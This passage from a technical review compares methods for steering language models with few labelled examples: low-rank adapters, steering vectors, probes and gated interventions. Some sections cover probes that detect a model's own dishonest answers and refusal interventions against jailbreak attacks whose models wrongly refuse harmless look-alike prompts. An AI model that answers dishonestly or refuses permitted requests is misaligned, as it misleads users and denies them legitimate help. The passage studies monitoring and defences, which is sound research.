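where a probe trained on up to 200 labelled prompts supplies the direction d, and the completions determine only the vector c and the number b. This is a rank-1 map with its push direction fixed in advance. In reduced-rank regression, finding the direction accounted for most of the cost of each rank when examples were few.

CLAS averaged 79.1% on the ten tasks in the table, compared with about 75% for rank-1 LoRA and ReFT. With 100 completions, LoRA averaged 85.0% on all eleven tasks and CLAS averaged 82.7%. This is the pattern to expect if a fixed direction adds some bias and reduces variance, although CLAS was ahead again with 450 completions.

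### A task where supervision mattered more than rank

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, trained LoRA adapters of ranks 1 and 16 on Qwen3.5 0.8B and compared them on two kinds of spatial puzzle. In one, the model must say whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, left or right of an observer. In the other, StepGame, it must work out where one object is relative to another from a chain of statements about their positions. Training mostly started from a version of the model already edited to stop it from looping.

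| Training | Landmark puzzles | StepGame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Rank 1, 7,168 worked solutions | 100% | 98.8% |
| Rank 16, 7,168 worked solutions | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| Rank 16, 1,792 worked solutions | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Rank 16, 448 worked solutions | 95.8% | 90.7% |
| Rank 16, 7,168 answers only | 23.7% | 12.2% |

Rank 1 was enough, and removing the worked solutions hurt performance far more than any change in rank or sample size. An answer to a landmark puzzle picks one of four options, so it carries at most two bits of information. A worked solution also specifies the intermediate steps, much as a vector response gives a regression more information than a single grade does.

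The rank-16 adapter got more than 90% of the puzzles right with 448 examples, even though it had about 24,000 trainable parameters per example. The ratio of parameters to examples would not have predicted this accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained each adapter only once, so the four-point gap between ranks 1 and 16 on StepGame could be due to chance.

Training damaged a related skill even at low rank. Before training, the model correctly answered 94% of questions about distances on a map and 92% of questions that used the same arithmetic but were about products. After training, it scored between 0% and 2% with either a rank-1 or a rank-16 adapter. The adapters made the model apply the StepGame procedure to every map question and answer with a direction instead of the requested letter. Limiting the adapters' complexity did not confine the change here, because the training data contained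 no examples of when not to use the procedure.

### When a higher rank helps

In image classification, a much higher rank can improve accuracy even with very few examples. *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2025) adapted a model trained on everyday photographs to medical and satellite images. The table gives accuracy after training on one example per class.

| Dataset | Rank 8 | Rank 256 |
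|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (tumour tissue) | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 46.4% | 50.1% |
| Resisc45 (aerial images) | 39.0% | 39.4% |
| Retinopathy (eye disease) | 26.3% | 67.4% |
| Mean | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Almost all the gain comes from the eye-disease images. Without them, rank 256 leads by only 1.4 points. Accuracy may also be a poor measure for that dataset. Most eyes in a typical screening programme are healthy, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "no disease" can score well.

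On three other medical tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that rank 256 beat rank 8 by 3.4 points with one example per class and by 1.4 points with five, and that the two were level with ten. If estimation error were the main problem, the larger adapter should have done worst relative to the smaller one with one example. The AUROC results are less clear. The main comparison reports averages of 71.8% for rank 8 and 72.9% for rank 256, but a later table in the same paper reports 73.1% for rank 8, which would put it ahead.

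Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of high rank to the gap between the photographs and the new images. Rank made less difference on tasks closer to the original photographs. This fits the bias-variance account, since a large, unfamiliar change may need many directions, while one may be enough for a change that draws on abilities the model already has. How rank is divided among the weight matrices also matters. Their method, which sets each matrix's rank based on how evenly its singular values are spread, did better than uniform rank 256 with about a quarter as many trainable parameters.

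High rank is more clearly harmful when the model must keep its other abilities. In *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation*, Akbarian Bafghi, Bagwell and colleagues (2025) adapted the image model DINO to two new datasets at ranks from 4 to 256. Its accuracy on the original images fell at higher ranks. At rank 256, it fell by about 3% after adaptation to one dataset and 4% after adaptation to the other.

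They also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the large ImageNet collection. LoRA at rank 128 lowered its performance on untrained tasks by an average of 17%, about as much as training all the weights did. Keeping the same rank but activating only 6.25% of the LoRA blocks kept the drop to 5.7% or less. The experiment had plenty of examples, so a small sample can't explain this kind of damage.

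### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree about the best rank partly because they measure different things. In Arunan J's runs on DistilBERT, rank 64 had a higher sentiment loss than rank 8 but slightly better accuracy, 84.0% against 83.0%. This can happen because loss penalises overconfidence in wrong answers, while accuracy depends only on how many answers are wrong. A high rank can therefore look better in a study that measures accuracy on the training task, and a low rank in one that measures loss or other abilities.

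Regularisation also differed, though weight decay probably had little effect. Arunan J used none, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.05. At their learning rate of 0.001, that shrinks the parameters by 0.005% per update, or less than 5% over 1,000 updates. Choosing the best checkpoint on validation data probably mattered more. Zhang and colleagues did this for each adapter, whereas Arunan J trained every adapter for three passes through the data.

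Rank also doesn't fully measure an adapter's size. The rank-1 adapter for the spatial puzzles changed many matrices in all 24 layers, so it had 676,416 trainable parameters, 165 times as many as a steering vector at d = 4,096. For a developer with few examples, the experiments give no reason to expect a steady gain from raising the rank. A sensible plan is to start at rank 1, tune the learning rate and stopping point, and try a higher rank only if the model still can't fit the training examples.

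### Training on one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised steering vectors on a single training example. Some of these vectors also changed safety-relevant behaviour on other prompts. This seems to contradict the averaging formula, which gives a mean difference from one pair a cosine of only 0.22 with μ when R = 20.

An optimised vector doesn't estimate μ, so there is no contradiction. A mean difference includes every difference between the two texts, whereas the gradient measures how each coordinate affects the chosen output. If most of the variation between texts lies in directions that don't affect that output, that variation adds noise to the mean difference but not to the gradient.

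For a small push, the argument can be made precise. Let gᵢ be the sensitivity of the behaviour score to the activation on prompt i. A vector optimised on prompt 1, starting from zero, points along g₁. Suppose the sensitivities on different prompts share a common part, and let R_g be the total variance around it divided by its squared length. The cosine between g₁ and the common part is then about

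1/√(1 + R_g).

This is the averaging formula with n = 1, applied to sensitivities instead of activations. One example gives a cosine of 0.71 if R_g is 1, but only 0.22 if R_g is 20, in which case the vector will probably transfer badly. A developer could estimate R_g from the gradients on a few dozen prompts, using the same pairwise products as for R.

A vector can also steer well without being close to μ. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the directions learned by LoRA and ReFT had average absolute cosines of only 0.01 to 0.05 with probe directions, while random directions at d = 4,096 would average about 0.012. Yet the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. Even random directions worked on some tasks when CLAS learned how strongly to push along them. They averaged 61% to 72% in the three larger models, compared with 84% to 88% for probe directions. These interventions act at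 every layer and adapt to the activation, so a fixed vector at one layer is less able to compensate for a poor direction.

One example still leaves most of the vector undetermined, because requiring a certain change in one score puts only one condition on 4,096 numbers. In the linear approximation, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest vector that meets the condition. If it starts from a random vector, the part perpendicular to g₁ remains in the result and may cause side effects. Starting at zero and limiting the length therefore supply constraints that would otherwise have to come from additional examples.

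Neither precaution ensures that the vector captures the behaviour rather than the wording of the example, and more data of the same kind may not either. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a steering vector of 2,048 numbers, trained on 48,000 examples of a numerical task, worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on altered ones, such as the same numbers written out as English words.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves, for a simplified model, that fine-tuning on some facts can make others accessible, because the question format becomes a trigger for knowledge the model already has. This requires the examples to cover enough of the phrasings through which the model first learned its facts, and low-rank training needs wider coverage than full training. The spatial adapters had similar limits. Their accuracy was still 82% on puzzles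 that used sentence patterns left out of training, but only 33% to 50% on unseen combinations of a familiar heading and a familiar answer. A developer with one real example should therefore test the vector on prompts that differ from that example in more than wording.

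## How methods compare when examples are few

Published comparisons only partly support the prediction that simple interventions do best with few examples and fall behind as the data grow, which is what we should see if estimation error is the main problem in small samples. Sometimes a simple method leads at first and a more complicated one overtakes it, but some complicated interventions are already well ahead with 12 contrastive pairs.

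### The SteerScope comparison

In the broadest test, Yang and colleagues used SteerScope, a suite they released in October 2026, to measure the side effects of 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The methods range from the mean difference, which needs no gradient descent, to LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompting. As a control, they computed a mean difference after shuffling the labels.

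SteerScope uses the data format and scoring from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Each concept has 144 labelled rows, which form 72 pairs in SteerScope. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one expresses the concept. A language model grades each steered response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a single zero makes it zero. A method's gain is its overall score minus the unsteered model's.

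For sample efficiency, Yang and colleagues trained each method on 6, 12, 36, 72 and 144 rows per concept and expressed the gain from n rows as a share of the gain from all 144:

efficiency(n) = 100% × gain(n)/gain(144).

They left out methods whose full-data gain was below 0.1, because dividing by a number close to zero gives unstable shares. To measure sample sensitivity, they trained each method on five different sets of 24 rows, calculated the standard deviation of the gain across the five sets for each concept, and averaged these standard deviations over concepts. A low value means that the gain depends little on which examples the developer has.

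In the 9B model, the mean difference and HyperSteer achieved a relatively large share of their full-data gain with only a few rows of data. HyperSteer also learns from the examples of other concepts, so its row count understates how much data it uses. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and A-PSR needed more rows to come close to their full-data gains. ReFT-r1 learns one vector that both detects a concept and steers toward it. A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by adding a vector at every layer, with a strength that depends on the activation.

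### Shares and absolute gains

The table gives average gains. The figures for 144 rows come from a separate test with different prompts and only text concepts, so results for the two sizes are only roughly comparable. The differences between the tests probably have a small effect, since the gains of two prompting methods, which don't use the rows, differed by less than 8% between the tests.

| Method | 2B, 24 rows | 2B, 144 rows | 9B, 24 rows | 9B, 144 rows |
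|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| S-PSR | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Mean difference | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

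With 24 rows in the 2B model, LoReFT, the main form of ReFT, was much steadier relative to its gain than the mean difference was. LoReFT gained 0.53 with a sensitivity (standard deviation) of 0.12, about a quarter of its gain. The mean difference gained only 0.03, and its sensitivity of 0.04 was larger than that gain. Its sensitivity was lower than LoReFT's mostly because it hardly changed the score with any set of examples. The control with shuffled labels had a similar sensitivity of 0.03.

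Comparing methods by their share of the full-data gain can also mislead, because each method is measured against its own full-data gain. In the 9B model with 24 rows, the mean difference reached about 60% of its full-data gain. S-PSR, a version of A-PSR that acts at one layer, reached about 50%, but its gain was more than twice as large. For someone who has only 24 rows, the gains themselves are the better comparison. The share helps in deciding whether to collect more rows, since it indicates how much a method could still gain from them.

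The averaging formula predicts a high share for the mean difference. With R = 20, its cosine with μ is 0.61 from 12 pairs and 0.88 from 72, so at a fixed length the smaller sample's vector pushes 69% as far along μ. The share in the 9B model was close to this, at 60%, but in the 2B model it was only about 12%. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because a response scores zero if a slightly weaker push leaves the concept out. The layer may also matter, because Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model.

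The 9B results show the predicted crossover for LoRA and FLAS, which uses one network to produce the interventions for all concepts. With 24 rows, the mean difference gained more than either method. With 144 rows, LoRA gained about twice as much as the mean difference, and FLAS about two and a half times as much. But A-PSR and LoReFT were far ahead of the mean difference at both row counts, as was LoRA in the 2B model. If the mean difference ever beats them in these cases, it must do so with fewer than 24 rows.

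LoReFT leads even though its rank-4 changes at four layers have at least 32 times as many parameters as a steering vector. It trains on only about 12 of the 24 rows, those whose responses express the concept. But each response provides a target for every token, so 12 responses contain far more information than 12 labels.

Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full data and kept it for the smaller samples. This could disadvantage the mean difference, since Bas and Novak found that vectors from small datasets do best at lower strengths. LoRA and LoReFT had only one strength setting. The gradient-trained methods, including these two, may have been disadvantaged in another way, because fewer rows can also mean fewer updates. With the listed settings, ReFT-r1 passes through the data three times in batches of six, so it makes 72 updates with 144 rows, 12 with 24 rows and 3 with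 6 rows. Training it for longer might therefore reduce the amount of data it appears to need.

Most of the concepts are topics rather than safety behaviours. A method that gets a model to mention a bridge when answering unrelated questions may not make it honest, and the methods could rank differently for honesty. Both models are also small by current standards.

### Prompting without examples

Prompting needs no training examples. For each concept, a larger language model wrote a short instruction telling the model to include the concept in every answer. These instructions gained more than any method trained on 24 rows. With 144 rows, A-PSR overtook prompting in both models and LoReFT overtook it in the 2B model, so here too the simplest approach led when examples were few.

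Prompting looks even better when side effects are considered. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven measures of side effects, each scaled to its possible range, and compared the average with how strongly the responses expressed the concept. No activation steering method produced stronger expression of the concept than prompting did without also causing larger side effects. In the 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

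This result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. For 99.8% of a million random sets of weights on the 2B model, and 99.9% on the 9B model, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figures were 89% and 92%. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that prompting steered both models better than every other method they tested, with fine-tuning second.

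Prompting suits topics because they are easy to name and the model's training data already covers them, so a description takes the place of examples. A behaviour that is hard to describe, or that the model doesn't reliably produce on request, would be a harder test of prompting.

### Toxicity from 32 sentences

In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce toxicity by putting the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each text that a model had to continue. On a standard set of prompts, this increased the share of toxic continuations in three of the four models. One fixed sentence is a weak form of prompting, but the result shows that prompting isn't always the best choice when examples are few.

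LinEAS learns from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Like Linear-AcT, it rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activation. Linear-AcT fits each layer separately in closed form, whereas LinEAS trains all the layers together by gradient descent. For each coordinate, LinEAS separately sorts the steered values from the toxic sentences and the unsteered values from the non-toxic ones. The loss adds up the squared differences between the two sorted lists over all coordinates and layers. Because the lists are sorted, the loss compares the two distributions, so the sentences don't have to be paired.

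The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic on deliberately difficult prompts, averaged over four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Method | 32 sentences of each kind | 1,024 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Mean difference, middle layer | 19.7% | 20.1% |
| ReFT | 15.0% | 17.2% |
| ITI-C | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 12.2% | 10.2% |
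| LinEAS | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| LoRA with reinforcement learning | 5.8% | 3.2% |

With 32 sentences of each kind, LinEAS had the lowest average among the methods in the table that learn only from the sentences. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one point in every model. With 1,024 of each kind, its lead nearly disappeared. Linear-AcT was slightly better in three of the models, and ITI-C, which adds a fixed vector found by a linear classifier, was better in the fourth. Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as ahead by a large margin with 1,024 sentences, but their numbers contradict this.

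Contrary to the prediction, ITI-C improved the most with extra data, even though it adds only a constant shift and is simpler than the other two methods. Its average fell by 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 for Linear-AcT and 1.2 for LinEAS. A likely reason is that a classifier's direction depends on the within-class covariance, which is hard to estimate from 64 sentences. An intervention with few parameters can still need a lot of data if the method of estimating them is sensitive to noise.

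Adding the mean difference at a single middle layer had little effect, whatever the sample size. When Rodríguez and colleagues added it at every layer, toxicity fell, but so did general knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, the MMLU score dropped from 53% to 27% with 32 sentences of each kind and to 46% with 1,024. The larger drop with fewer sentences is consistent with sampling error. The comparison somewhat favours ITI-C, because the researchers tuned its strength but left the mean difference's at 1.

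Among the methods in the table, the LoRA adapters had the most parameters and the lowest average toxicity at both sample sizes. But they had a large advantage because the classifier that graded the final test also supplied the reward during training. The classifier could grade every new continuation the model wrote, so the adapters learned from many more labels than there were sentences in the sample.

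With so little data, LinEAS also had to be kept from changing the model too much. On Qwen 7B, 100 training steps had only a mild effect, 1,000 worked well, and 10,000 gradually damaged other abilities. A penalty that left about 99% of the coordinates unchanged preserved the reduction in toxicity and slightly improved general performance.

### Gated ReFT with 20 to 200 questions

Language models tend to rely too much on documents supplied with a question. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat to point out when a document is unhelpful or contradicts what the model learned in training, and then to answer from what it learned. The model should still use the document if it can't answer without it. The researchers scaled ReFT's change to the activation by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation. The intervention has rank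 4, acts at one layer and has about 36,900 trainable parameters, including the gate's.

They trained it on 100 questions the model could answer without a document and 100 it couldn't. Pairing these questions with different kinds of document made 400 examples. The table gives accuracy on questions not used in training. The first two columns cover questions the model could answer without a document, and the last covers questions it couldn't.

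| Method | Contradictory document | Irrelevant document | Helpful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.3% | 53.1% | 97.1% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 27.4% | 52.2% | 89.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9% | 54.1% | 93.1% |
| ReFT without the gate | 45.4% | 73.0% | 88.4% |
| ReFT with the gate | 61.2% | 73.2% | 97.0% |

Zeng and colleagues then varied the sample from 10 to 100 questions of each kind. With 20 of each, the gated method already improved on the untrained model, and its accuracy was stable from about 60 of each. It also raised accuracy from 42% to 63% on a different collection of contradictory documents.

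The gate adds about 4,100 parameters to ReFT, but it improved the results even with this little data. It probably helped that Zeng and colleagues trained the gate directly on extra labels, which mark whether the model needs an intervention on each training example. When they kept the gate but dropped this part of the training, accuracy on contradictory documents fell to 36.5%, below ReFT with no gate.

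LoRA's failure is harder to explain. Its 2.1 million parameters should have been enough to fit 400 examples closely, but accuracy on contradictory and irrelevant documents barely changed. Too little training or too low a learning rate seems a more likely cause than estimation error. Hsu and colleagues' rank-1 LoRA adapters learned most of their tasks from 100 completions.

### Turning a steering vector into weight changes

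Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a mean difference to decide how to change a model's weights. They compute one vector for each layer's attention block and another for its MLP block (the part of the layer that processes each token separately). Then they look at the smaller components of each block, which are attention heads and single neurons. For each component, they calculate the cosine c between its average output and the block's vector. The component's weights receive a rank-1 change of size

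λ = sign(c) · max(|c| − ρα, 0)/(ρ(1 − α)).

Components whose outputs have little to do with the behaviour stay unchanged. Among the rest, outputs that already point along the vector become stronger, and those that oppose it become weaker. The constants ρ and α control how large the changes are and how many components they affect.

The method can edit many components without examples for each one. The labelled examples determine the vectors, and the model's existing weights and average activations largely determine how to distribute the changes. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the edits raised the refusal rate under two jailbreak attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%, but lowered average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions from 35.5% to 28.0%.

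Sun and colleagues compared these edits with full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA, both trained on the positive examples from the same deliberately small datasets. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but the models often refused harmless requests too and did worse on the other tests. It improved truthfulness modestly, but other abilities again declined somewhat. It shortened the models' reasoning about as well as activation steering did. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect on any of the three behaviours.

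Steer2Edit had more information than the fine-tuned models did. It also used the negative examples, and its settings came from a search on held-out data that started with 125 combinations. Not all the datasets were tiny, either. For shorter reasoning, the positive examples were the shortest 5% of the model's solutions to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. That would be about 370 solutions if there was one for each of the 7,473 problems. If a rank-1 adapter learns almost nothing from hundreds of solutions, the cause is probably a problem with the training rather than a shortage of data. The comparison used only one sample size for each behaviour, so it is also unclear whether fine-tuning would overtake Steer2Edit with more examples.

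## Using other data when labelled examples are scarce

A developer with three verified cases of misconduct may also have thousands of ordinary records, a written description of the misconduct, and data on other behaviours. Each can replace some of the missing examples but can also introduce its own bias.

### Many ordinary examples and a few bad ones

Without matched pairs, the steering vector is the average of n₁ bad activations minus the average of n₀ ordinary ones. The two averages come from separate samples, so their errors add:

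E‖v̂ − μ‖² = tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₀)/n₀,

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices within the two classes. Extra ordinary examples shrink only the second term, so the most they can do is remove it. If the classes vary equally, this halves the error that equal numbers would give. Ten ordinary examples for every bad one already provide 90% of that reduction.

The table assumes that each class has a total variance of 20 times ‖μ‖².

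| Bad examples | Cosine with μ, as many ordinary examples | Cosine with μ, 1,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Matched pairs can still be better than a large unmatched collection, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels what the two texts share. Suppose both classes have total variance T, and the two activations in a pair have a correlation of k. The error is 2(1 − k)T/n₁ with n₁ pairs, and T/n₁ with n₁ examples of one class and unlimited unmatched examples of the other, so pairs give a smaller error if k is above 0.5.

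A developer who has both can combine them. Let x̄₁ and x̄₀ be the averages over the bad and ordinary halves of the pairs, and m₀ the average over all ordinary examples. The estimate

x̄₁ − kx̄₀ − (1 − k)m₀

has an error of (1 − k²)T/n₁, which is never worse than either alternative. At k = 0.8, the three errors are 0.40, 1 and 0.36 times T/n₁. Statisticians call this a control variate. It requires the ordinary halves of the pairs to resemble the larger collection.

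These limits apply to the mean difference. A probe also depends on the within-class covariance, which thousands of ordinary examples help estimate if bad examples vary in roughly the same way. Probes can therefore gain more from ordinary data than the formula suggests.

### Detecting spam and dishonesty from a few positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim measured this gain using probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam emails and probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect that model's own dishonest answers. They trained each probe on a few positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed set of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They gave the rare positives extra weight when training the linear probes, so that the negatives didn't dominate the fit.

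The table shows how much the larger set of negatives changed the results, averaged over the five best probes. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
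| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

AUROC improved almost only with ten or fewer positives, as expected if a larger sample leaves less error to remove. The last two rows show how the email probes performed on text messages, which were not in their training data. Here the extra negatives lowered recall, perhaps because the probes learned more from them about ordinary emails than about ordinary messages. For a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms, this loss of recall matters more than the small gain in AUROC.

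### Synthetic examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini read the one to ten real spam emails and write new ones. Adding one synthetic email per real one raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Performance declined when they expanded the set to ten or twenty times its original size, especially when they started with very few real emails. Although the synthetic emails were new texts, some were very similar to each other, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o mini's style.

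A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose there are three real examples and the class has a variance of 20‖μ‖². The synthetic examples vary as much as real ones, but their mean is at a squared distance of 8‖μ‖² from the true class mean. The errors in the estimated class mean, in units of ‖μ‖², are as follows.

| Size of the expanded set | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
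| Real examples only | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 2 times | 3.33 | 2.00 | 5.33 |
| 3 times | 2.22 | 3.56 | 5.78 |
| 10 times | 0.67 | 6.48 | 7.15 |
| 20 times | 0.33 | 7.22 | 7.55 |

A few synthetic examples help because they remove more variance than they add bias. Adding more moves the estimate toward the centre of the synthetic examples. The distance of 8 is invented. The actual distance probably shrinks when the model that writes the synthetic examples is given more real ones, which would explain why the decline was worst with very few real examples.

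The effect of synthetic examples also depends on the type of probe. Probes that compare an activation with the two class averages got much worse with many synthetic examples. Probes built on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features of which only a few are active, kept improving even at twenty times.

Steering can also produce synthetic examples. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered OLMo 2 7B toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers that contradict a supplied document. They then replaced the real examples of bad behaviour in a detector's training data with the steered responses. The best steering setting produced a better detector than prompting the model for the bad behaviour in three of the four cases, but only 29 of 112 settings beat prompting. Picking the best setting by its test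 result also biases the comparison in favour of steering.

Stronger steering made the responses show the behaviour more clearly but usually made them more alike. For sycophancy and unfaithful answers, the settings that produced the behaviour most strongly tended to give worse detectors. This approach doesn't yet solve the problem of having only three examples, because Deshpande and colleagues used 128 pairs to build each vector and 200 more examples to tune it.

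### From a detector to an intervention

The probes in these experiments only read activations. To make one part of an intervention, the developer uses it as a gate:

h → h + αg(h)v,

where g(h) is close to 1 when the detector fires and close to 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector catches 60% of bad cases and wrongly fires on 1% of ordinary ones. If every firing has the same effect as ungated steering, the gated intervention keeps 60% of the benefit and causes 1% of the side effects on ordinary prompts.

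Even so, most firings will be false if the behaviour is rare. If one case in 10,000 is bad, this detector would fire falsely about 167 times for each bad case it catches, so the push has to be fairly harmless on ordinary prompts. A gate meant to prevent a dishonest answer also has to fire before the model has finished writing it, whereas Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty probes read the answer itself.

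### Restraining an intervention with ordinary prompts

Ordinary prompts can also restrain an intervention directly, by showing which activations it should leave alone. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do this for a map that makes a model refuse jailbreak attempts. It replaces h with h + αΔh, where Δ is a d × d matrix. The aim is for Δh to be near zero on ordinary prompts and near a refusal vector r on harmful ones. The fit has three steps:

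1. Collect activations H from ordinary prompts, one per column, and find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ.
2. Keep the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, typically 60% of them. Ordinary activations have very small components along these. Let P be the projection onto them.
3. Use ridge regression to find the matrix that maps the projected activations of harmful prompts to r.

Although Δ has d² entries, the solution always has rank 1 because every harmful prompt has the same target. The formula reduces to Δh = (w·Ph)r for a single vector w, so AlphaSteer is a fixed steering vector with a linear gate that has one weight per direction.

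In Qwen2.5 7B, adding r to every prompt raised the average refusal rate under seven kinds of attack from 21% to 100%, but cut accuracy on school mathematics from 96% to 1%. With AlphaSteer, the model refused 97% of the attacks and solved 95% of the mathematics problems.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, use a gate with much less to learn from ordinary prompts. They find the k leading principal components V of the activations on prompts that need steering, and compute the share of a new activation's squared distance from their mean m that lies along those components:

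s = ‖Vᵀ(h − m)‖²/‖h − m‖².

FineSteer's gate is a logistic function of a·s + b. Ordinary prompts help set only the numbers a and b. When the gate opens, FineSteer adds a prompt-dependent vector built from clusters of differences between wanted and unwanted responses.

AlphaSteer normally uses about 12,000 ordinary prompts. Weng and colleagues also trained both methods with only 2,000. The table gives the percentage of safe but dangerous-sounding questions each model answered, and its accuracy on school mathematics.

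| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, safe questions | Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, safe questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.8 | 87 | 96.4 | 97 |
| AlphaSteer, 2,000 prompts | 60.0 | 87 | 70.4 | 55 |
| AlphaSteer, usual data | 88.0 | 91 | 95.7 | 95 |
| FineSteer, 2,000 prompts | 89.9 | 92 | 95.5 | 94 |
| FineSteer, usual data | 90.6 | 89 | 96.0 | 95 |

AlphaSteer needs more data than FineSteer, possibly because it has to find out which directions ordinary activations leave empty. When d = 4,096, a sample of 2,000 activations leaves at least 2,096 directions empty. AlphaSteer treats all of them as safe to use, although new ordinary prompts may have large components along some of them. FineSteer doesn't have to identify empty directions, but it does need its gate. Removing the gate cut Qwen's mathematics accuracy to 34%.

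This saving is of limited use to a developer with few bad examples, because ordinary prompts are easy to get. FineSteer estimates its components V from prompts that need steering, and this test did not reduce the number of those prompts.

Using ordinary prompts in training limits an intervention's effect only on similar inputs. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer on harmless prompts designed to share the wording or structure of harmful ones. For each model, they took 50 harmful prompts the model had answered and generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours of each. The arrows show the change from no steering to AlphaSteer.

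| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 87.7% | 97.1% → 73.8% | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 65.8% | 98.8% → 94.8% | −10.2 |

Llama lost the least general knowledge but refused by far the most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so neither test can replace the other. Most of the prompts it wrongly refused shared a harmful prompt's structure rather than its words. Including such prompts among the ordinary ones is a sensible precaution. Canesse and colleagues gave AlphaSteer about 1,500 harmful prompts per model, so these figures don't show how well it would work with only a handful.

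### Predicting a vector from a description

Data on other behaviours can help even when the new one has no labelled examples. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) train a network to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector that makes a frozen model produce the desired text. The network starts as a copy of the frozen model with its later layers removed. In the best version, it also reads the frozen model's activations on the user's prompt, so the vector can differ between prompts.

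The training data cover up to about 16,000 concepts, with 72 prompts for each. The table gives scores from 0 to 2 on 500 concepts left out of training. ReFT-r1 needs examples of each concept, so it can't be tested this way, and its scores come from a different set of 500 concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| HyperSteer, description and user's prompt | 0.61 | 0.93 |
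| HyperSteer, description only | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on each concept | 0.51 | 0.63 |

On new concepts, the full version scored higher than ReFT-r1, even though ReFT-r1 had labelled examples of those concepts. Prompting, which also needs only a description of the concept, scored higher than both. Each doubling of the number of training concepts raised the full version's score on new concepts by roughly the same amount.

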